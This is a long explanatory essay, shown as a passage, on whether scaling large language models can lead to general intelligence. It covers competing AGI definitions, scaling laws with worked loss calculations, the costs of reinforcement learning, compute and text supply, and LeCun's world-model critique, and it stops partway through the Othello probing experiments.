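# The limits of large language models as a route to general intelligence, and their effect on public and investor expectations

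## Language models, general intelligence and three kinds of limit

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, reason and act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. LLMs have proved open mathematical conjectures, but they also make false statements, fail some easy questions on repeated tries and leave real work unfinished. Researchers disagree about whether more of the same training will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people across most intellectual tasks. They disagree partly because the words "general" and "limit" are used loosely. Both are easier to define once we know how a model is made.

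### How developers build and run a language model

An LLM works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word, rather than on letters or whole words. Software cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network a very large body of text and compare each prediction with the token that actually followed. The penalty for one prediction is

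loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

A network that gave the right token a probability of one half pays 0.69, and one that gave it one in a hundred pays 4.6. An algorithm called gradient descent then nudges the network's parameters, or weights, in the direction that lowers the average penalty. Parameters are the numbers that set how strongly the network's units connect. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion, by the count in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. (Transformer is a publication about AI. It shares its name with the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that LLMs still use.)

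The network learns facts about chemistry or the rules of French grammar because doing so lowers the penalty, and nobody enters them by hand. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), describes the result as reconstructive memory, in which the model rebuilds a memory from scattered bits of information instead of looking it up in a fixed store. This is one reason a fluent answer can be wrong.

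Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to shape how the model answers. At first this was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers now increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which they give the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding problems or proofs, reward the attempts that pass, and repeat. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, and that models still perform poorly in open-ended situations with no clear right move.

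A trained model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and then predicts the next. Each token takes one pass through the network, so a model that writes out pages of working before it answers uses more computing power on the question. Researchers call this test-time compute. Developers also connect models to tools such as calculators, search engines and programs that run code. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first gathers documents relevant to the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. How much this helps depends on the quality of the documents, and AAAI notes that a system searching the whole web may work satirical stories into its answer.

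A language model's weights stay fixed after release. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the current approach as pretraining followed by several stages of fine-tuning, after which the parameters are frozen. If a user explains something to the model, it can use the explanation for as long as the explanation remains in the text it is processing. An application can also save notes and feed them back in later, but neither the explanation nor the notes change the weights.

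### Three definitions of general intelligence

People who ask whether such a system is, or could become, generally intelligent often have different tests in mind.

The most practical of the three is in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, since computer work is only part of them. He tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November 2026. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a small light-up keyboard for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. It also rebuilt a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick found no major errors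 in the scholarship. But the first version was accurate and joyless, the next was a children's game, and Mollick had to point out both problems. He called the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is expert at some tasks and well behind people at others.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of LLMs, helped write it. The paper takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results, and makes each worth ten points.

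| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total is a rough guide at best. The group concedes that the equal weights are a choice, and a sum can hide a severe gap. A system with 90 points and none for memory storage would still have "a form of amnesia". The total also doesn't measure usefulness. GPT-5 loses points for handling images and sound slowly, which matters little to someone who wants a contract checked.

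François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, proposed the third definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. If two systems play chess equally well but one needed a thousandth of the practice, that one is more intelligent. Skill that comes from adding more training data does not count. People learn to drive with far less practice than Waymo's driving system needed. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, according to *Transformer*. Waymo's system is not an LLM, but LLMs also need very large amounts of data.

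Applied to Fable 5.2, the three definitions part ways. Mollick says almost. Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but a ceiling is easy to work out. They treat long inputs and document search as workarounds that mask a missing memory, so a model with fixed weights would probably get nothing for memory storage and could reach 90 at most, even with full marks everywhere else. On Chollet's definition, Mollick's demonstrations settle very little. They show skill, and leave open how much training it took to get there. (GPT-5's score has a hint on this point. It earned full marks in mathematics and none for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's guesses.)

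Google DeepMind uses another definition, which compares systems with skilled people. To count as "competent" AGI, a system has to beat half of them across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of this scheme placed current systems one level lower, at "emerging". So a claim that AGI has arrived, or is decades away, means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

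### Present failures, limits of the method, limits in principle

"Limit" is just as ambiguous. It can mean something today's models get wrong, something the current training method cannot fix, or something no model of this kind could ever do.

Spelling is a good example of a present failure. Hendrycks and colleagues asked models questions such as which letter is most likely missing in "do_r". GPT-4 got no credit for letters, which the group attributed partly to the model's difficulty in identifying the letters within tokens. GPT-5 also takes in tokens but got full credit, so it would have been wrong, though natural, to conclude in 2023 that a network that takes in tokens can never handle letters.

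Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total score more than doubled, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. A bigger model trained in the same way and then frozen will have the same gap, so this is a limit of the training method. It need not be permanent. The same group suggests a module that keeps adjusting some of the weights as experience comes in. More broadly, *From AGI to ASI* says that human-level AGI will require some evolution of the current approach.

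Showing that a limit holds in principle requires an argument that covers every possible setting of the weights. One such argument is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before producing output. If a problem needs more steps as the question gets longer, and those steps cannot be shortened or run in parallel, then beyond some length no transformer of a given depth can answer it in a single pass, however long it is trained. This limit applies only to a single pass. A model that writes out its working gets a new pass for every token, and a model that can run code can hand the steps to an ordinary program. A proof about the network alone may therefore have little bearing on the system people use. *From AGI to ASI* does mention fundamental complexity-theoretic limitations of current architectures, but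 only as something that a future change of paradigm might overcome.

People often mistake reports of present failures for proofs of this last sort. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys a large body of research and reserves the label "fundamental" for failures that are usually intrinsic to LLM architectures and appear across many tasks. But breadth alone cannot show that a failure is intrinsic to the architecture. Today's models share an architecture, much of their training data and most of their training methods, so a failure common to all of them could come from any of these.

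Theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes, shows why the failures of current models are weak evidence that their architecture must fail. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4 struggled with tests that are trivial for children, and that later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many standard tests but failed after small changes in wording. They attribute the remaining gaps to the architecture, the training and the lack of a body. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, however, GPT-4 scored zero out of two for theory of mind and GPT-5 scored two out of two, though GPT-5 has no body and no announced break with the LLM design. This does not refute Song and colleagues' survey, which also covers long conversations and social judgment, and these are harder than short questions about who knows what. The case against the architecture would be stronger if the failure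 persisted in larger models and after a change of training data, and if there were an explanation of why the design rules out success.

### Where researchers stand

There are three broad, competing views. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) treats pure scaling and reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning as separate views, but both keep the same underlying network, so it is simpler to group them together.

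The first view is that current architectures may be enough for general intelligence, and that more computing power, data and training will remove the failures that matter. Supporters can point out that scaling has worked so far, and there is little hard evidence that it is about to stop.

The second is that a network trained on text lacks something that scaling cannot provide, most often a world model, which is an internal model of how things behave that lets a system predict the effects of actions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025).

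The third is that the approach is sound but a few discoveries are missing. One often suggested is a way for models to keep learning after release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" remain to be found.

The most-quoted survey of opinion is now old, since AAAI published it in March 2025, before GPT-5 and later models. Of those who answered, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer, so the 76% probably reflects a smaller group with a particular interest in the subject.

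The question was about scaling current AI approaches, which The Decoder's headline narrowed to language models. The headline of Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* went further and called the investment a "dead end". Someone who thinks LLMs need one more discovery would have answered "unlikely" without believing that the investment is a dead end.

No one seems to have asked the same question in a newer survey. The closest is a survey of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, who responded between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, expected it by 2050. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform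 the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists were asked when AGI would arrive but not how, so an answer of 2050 could come from someone who expects LLMs to get there or someone who expects another method to replace them.

These dates are uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent optimists about the field and that wording greatly affects the answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. Experts have also underestimated the pace of some nearer-term progress. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI no better than a 30% chance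 of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. The 2026 panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey had even closed, the research group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

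In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of employees. The statement also does not settle which of the three views is right, because a company could believe it is close to automating AI research and still think that important ideas are missing, if it expects its models to help find them.

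## The view that scale and more training are enough

The oldest argument for scale is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually outperform, "by a large margin", methods that build in human knowledge (Sutton, 2019). His examples predate chatbots. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human knowledge of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, when programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, progress then stalled, and the breakthrough came from search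 or learning on a larger scale. Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it improve every year relative to those that can't.

This argument from precedent gives a reason to bet on computing power, but no way to estimate how much a given result will take. Supporters use scaling laws to make that estimate.

### Scaling laws and a worked example

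A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, the average penalty for its wrong predictions, from its size, its data or the computing power spent on it. Researchers derive it by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%, as long as the model had enough text to learn from. The trends held over a more than millionfold range. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. Believers in scale saw these results as quantitative support for the Bitter Lesson.

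Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra computing power to train bigger models. With ten times the computing power, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that parameters and text should instead grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing power as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

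Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b the extra loss from its limited training text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, a and b to the data. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the two extra terms shrink as N and D grow.

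The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues read the results of 240 training runs off a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The old constants implied that a developer with Chinchilla's compute budget should use about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the original paper's other two methods and the 20 used to train Chinchilla. The corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658) give a ratio of about 20.

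Here is what those constants predict if both the parameters and the text of a Chinchilla-sized model grow tenfold.

| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^a | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| B/D^b | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Loss (L) | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

The loss falls by 4.4%, or by 6.0% with the original constants. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with model size (N) times the amount of training data (D), so this improvement takes about 100 times as much.

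It is less clear how far such a formula can be trusted beyond the models it came from. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check them. The advice to grow parameters and text together has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed the advice. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly extrapolates better, and on one set of training runs it cut the error for larger models by about two thirds. The exact numbers in the table are therefore open to revision, but the general shape is well supported.

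### Why a small fall in loss can bring a large gain on tasks

In the example, 100 times the computing power reduces the loss by only 4.4%, but most of the loss is E, which no model can remove. The larger model has eliminated 56% of the part that training can reduce. Small differences per token also add up over a passage, so a fall of 0.088 per token makes a typical 100-token passage about 6,000 times as probable under the larger model.

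By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 1.3% below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU. A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain on a test because the average loss mixes easy tokens with hard ones. Any decent model gives a high probability to "of" after "because", so a better model has little to gain there. It can gain a lot on the last digit of a sum or the name of an enzyme, which is the kind of knowledge exam questions test.

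Test scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve as general ability rises. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and plots each benchmark's scores against it. On the steep part of a curve, a little extra general ability raises the score a lot. The effect is larger on tasks with many steps. If a job needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of jobs, while a model that does so 99% of the time finishes 82%.

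This explains how modest gains in prediction can turn into large gains in ability, but developers can't use it to forecast which tasks will improve next or how much computing power those improvements will take.

### Newer ways to scale

Until about 2023, scaling mostly meant pretraining bigger models on more text. In a passage quoted in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that reinforcement learning became a new focus of scaling in 2024, when developers began using it to train models to write out chains of reasoning.

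Supporters of scaling still point to two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first model of this kind. Both plot o1's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, against computing power. One chart varies the computing power used for reinforcement learning during training, and the other varies test-time compute, the computing power the model uses to reason before answering. In both, the score rose steadily with each tenfold increase. Amodei said in an interview in February 2026 that "we're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training", according to a summary titled *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*.

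Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. In the simplest version, the copies attempt the same problem and the system keeps the best answer. In a team of agents, one copy divides up a job, others work on the parts, and others check the results. Both methods take a lot of computing power after training, and companies are quickly adding more. The table's growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), except for the figure on agents, which comes from its *Data Insights*.

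| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Capacity to run AI agents, in the latest year | 4.6× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since o1, a model trained in reasoning, appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. For scale, Epoch AI puts o1 at about 143 and its successor o3, released four months later, at about 147. The index is limited by the quality of its benchmarks, but its rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has stalled.

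The faster progress after 2024 is weaker evidence that size alone improved the models. Epoch AI fits a single fivefold growth trend to training compute from 2020 onward, so the speedup probably owes more to a new way of using computing power than to a sudden increase in the amount.

### Models that do AI research

Supporters of scaling argue that it will be enough even if today's models lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning after release. They expect larger and better trained models to become good at AI research, so that companies can run huge numbers of them to find whatever is missing. The improved models would then be better researchers, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The believer imagines millions of copies of "GPT-8"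 improving code and training settings to make GPT-9 cheaper and easier to develop.

AI companies now routinely use their models to help with their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement.

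The 80% figure needs some care, because writing code is only one part of research. Anthropic itself describes levels of responsibility, in which a junior engineer fixes a broken button on request, a more experienced one investigates why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. The amount of code a model writes is weak evidence of how well it can do that most senior work. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as the bottleneck. If coding takes half the time in a project, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed.

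Mukunda (2026) makes a broader version of the objection in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He points out that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, took 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the plants producing uranium and plutonium took 80%. He also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If ideas in AI get harder to find at a similar rate, large numbers of artificial researchers might only keep progress at its present pace.

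Supporters can reply that AI research is unusually well suited to automation. Mukunda himself thinks AI is strongest where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding. A researcher can test many ideas about training on a small model and see the loss within hours or days. Mukunda also mentions a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought, which gives roughly 60% odds that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one, even though it assumes that returns fall as software approaches its limits. This estimate assumes full automation, which is the part in dispute.

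The argument that scaled models can find whatever scaling leaves out concedes that scaling alone isn't enough. It works if a model can discover the missing piece without already having it, as might be true of a better training algorithm. But a researcher who chooses good problems draws on years of failed experiments, and if models can't learn from long experience, they may lack the ability they would need to discover how to learn from it. People could supply the missing judgment while models do most of the work, but this is close to the view that a few discoveries are still missing.

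### Shrinking returns and the supply of chips

The most obvious objection is that, under the formula itself, each tenfold increase in scale lowers the loss by less than the one before. In the worked example, growing parameters and text tenfold lowered the loss by 0.088. Doing it again would lower it by only 0.039 and take 100 times as much computing power as the first step. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that performance must flatten out eventually, since the loss can't fall to zero.

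Supporters accept the arithmetic but reply that computing power has been growing exponentially too. At a rate of 5× a year, it increases a hundredfold in a little under three years. Better algorithms bring further gains. They also argue that what matters to users is the score on tasks, which has so far risen steadily even as the loss falls by smaller steps.

Much therefore depends on whether the growth can last. Frontier developers' computing power has grown faster than the chip supply partly because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, theirs can grow only as fast as the world's.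 Keeping up fourfold growth would then require more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

Developers have also lengthened their training runs, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. It expects frontier companies to reach this length around 2027. Progress need not stop suddenly, since chips will still improve and researchers can train new models on a fixed budget. But anyone who extends the trend of the past six years into the mid-2030s is assuming an economic transformation, and advocates of scale should state that assumption.

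### The supply of text

Developers may run short of text sooner than chips. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's work, the world has about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a similar date. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 46,000 times as much computing power as Chinchilla. If computing power grew 5× a year from 2022, it would reach that level in just under seven years, by about the end of 2028. In practice, developers often use up text faster by training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

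Patel's sceptic said in 2023 that training a model to write a scientific paper would take 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. That estimate now looks wrong. No one has found the missing data, yet 6% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution, according to Epoch AI. The sceptic also said that no one had shown how to increase a model's underlying abilities with reinforcement learning.

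Patel's believer had guessed how it might work. Once a model gets a hard problem right one time in a hundred, training can reward that attempt and raise the success rate to ten in a hundred and then ninety, after which the developer moves on to harder problems. The model's own attempts become the training material, so the supply doesn't depend on how much people have written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works this way, and it largely answers the objection for mathematics and code. It helps much less with work such as a legal strategy or a history lesson, where no program can check whether an attempt was good. For that kind of work, developers still depend on human text, people's judgments, or the hope that skills learned in checkable subjects carry over.

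### What further reinforcement learning would cost

Even where data is plentiful, reinforcement learning may take a lot of compute to improve a model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to estimate how much from the few charts that OpenAI has published. In the o1 charts, 100 times more test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so matching the first gain would take another 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times more in total. Ord checked this against a later chart, in which a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

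He then compared the result with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier studies suggest that the same benefit takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Reinforcement learning requires twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute, so the same gain would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

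The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because companies were spending almost nothing on it. If it adds 1% to the cost of training, ten times more of it adds only 10%. But xAI indicated in July 2025 that it was spending about as much on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. From that level, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. By Ord's estimate, a gain the size of a full GPT generation would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and using as much electricity as the world does in five years. He concluded in November 2025 that there might be "another jump or two" before the cheap gains from reinforcement learning ended. Further gains would then have to come from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time somebody uses them.

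Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the framing useful but doubts the numbers. The slopes come from a handful of points on two models, both made when OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning. Better algorithms can make the slopes much steeper. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases in Ord's calculation from six to three, turning his millionfold increase into a thousandfold one. That would still take more than four years at the recent rate of growth.

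Epoch AI also points out that the cost of running models at a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to get 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $500 two years later. Costs may fall more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks.

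A year after Ord's essay, the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at the same rate. That doesn't refute him, because he had allowed for another jump or two, and companies don't publish how much reinforcement learning they use. His argument is best read as a warning about reinforcement learning at the efficiency it had in 2024 and 2025. The argument makes it implausible that companies can simply repeat that training on a vastly larger scale, but leaves open how much the method can improve.

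### "AI scaling myths" two years later

In June 2024, a few months before o1 appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI scaling myths* on their site AI as Normal Technology. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, and that no comparable law predicts the new abilities users care about. They added that companies were already using all the readily available text, and that a trend can end without warning. Processor clock speeds, for example, climbed for years and then stopped in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided further increases weren't worth the cost. They thought language models might have "a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left", or might already have reached the limit.

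For a while, events seemed to support those who doubted that scaling was enough. Late in 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, *Is AI progress slowing down?*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once perhaps the best-known advocate of scaling, later said that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer).

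But capabilities kept rising, and faster than before. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that capability was "no longer the barrier to adoption" and that building bigger models therefore made little business sense, which looks wrong in hindsight. Demand surged when models became good enough to do long coding tasks, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Narayanan and Kapoor were more accurate about synthetic data. They expected training on a model's own output to work well only in exceptional areas, and named code generation as a possible example.

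Whether the critics' main claim, that scaling would not be enough, has failed depends on what counts as scaling. If it means pretraining ever larger models on ever more text, they were right, because progress since 2024 has also needed reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If it means applying more computing power to Sutton's general methods, search and learning, the same progress supports scaling. The second meaning is more defensible but harder to prove wrong, since almost any future breakthrough that uses a lot of computing power would fit it.

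Sutton disagrees with the companies on this point. Amodei presents his view as an extension of the Bitter Lesson, but Sutton doubts that models which need trillions of tokens learn the way people do. His 2019 essay already contained a reason for that doubt. He wanted systems "that can discover like we can" and warned against filling them with what people have already discovered, which is a fair description of pretraining on human text.

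## The view that language models lack something scale cannot supply

Other researchers share Sutton's doubt that human text is enough. Yann LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what a mind needs to know about the physical world. Gary Marcus thinks neural networks generalise badly beyond their training data unless they can also work with explicit symbols. Yuan Cao and Tom Zahavy argue that recombining stored knowledge can't produce new concepts. These are all claims about the training method or the architecture, so counting the mistakes today's models make can't settle who is right, and each premise needs to be checked separately.

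### LeCun: text carries too little about the physical world

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and raised a reported $1 billion for his own company, AMI Labs, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, which is close to Chollet's definition. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), his slides for a lecture at Brown University, he says that people and animals use a mental model of the world, learned mainly through their senses, to predict the results of possible actions and choose one that serves their purpose. He argues that text records only a narrow part of what the senses take in, so a system that learns from text alone will never reach human-level intelligence, whatever its size.

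To show how narrow, he compares a large model's training text with what a four-year-old has seen.

| | Training text | A child's first four years |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20 to 30 trillion tokens | 16,000 waking hours |
| Rate | 3 bytes per token | 2 million bytes per second |
| Total | 60 to 90 trillion bytes | 115 trillion bytes |

The multiplication is right, and both totals are near 100 terabytes. (The slides use 30 trillion tokens. The range comes from an interview covered in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).) The totals show that a child takes in about as many bytes by eye in four years as a model does from most of the public internet, but they can't show that the text is too little.

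Raw bytes are also a poor measure of information. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants imply that even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 1.82 nats per token, which is 2.6 bits, or a third of a byte. The rest of LeCun's 3 bytes per token is predictable from context, so 30 trillion tokens hold closer to 10 trillion bytes of information than 90 trillion. By the same raw count, a child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 million bytes but learns almost nothing, so the visual total must shrink too, by an unknown amount.

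People who are blind from birth get none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they reach full human intelligence. LeCun could answer that they still touch, hear and move. That answer is fair, but it replaces a claim about the volume of data with one about the experience of acting on the world, which is closer to Sutton's argument.

The leading models no longer train on text alone. GPT-5 takes in images and sound, and it did better than GPT-4 at visual processing in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. LeCun may well be right about text-only models, but his case against current models depends on his further claim that they learn from images in the wrong way.

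How much these objections matter depends on the definition of general intelligence. In a recent lecture reported by Fortune (2026), LeCun said that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Mollick's definition covers only work on a computer, so a model could meet it without being able to clear a dinner table. LeCun's argument applies to this kind of AGI only if intellectual work also requires understanding objects and causes.

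### Whether next-token prediction can produce a world model

A network might build a world model from text because having one helps it predict the next token. Two experiments on small networks are the usual evidence for and against this.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's. The network was given only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its predicted move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when the first network had random weights. The researchers also altered the internal activity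 as if a disc had changed colour, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This last result is the most convincing, because a probe might find information that the network never uses. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and that a much simpler probe can then read the board.

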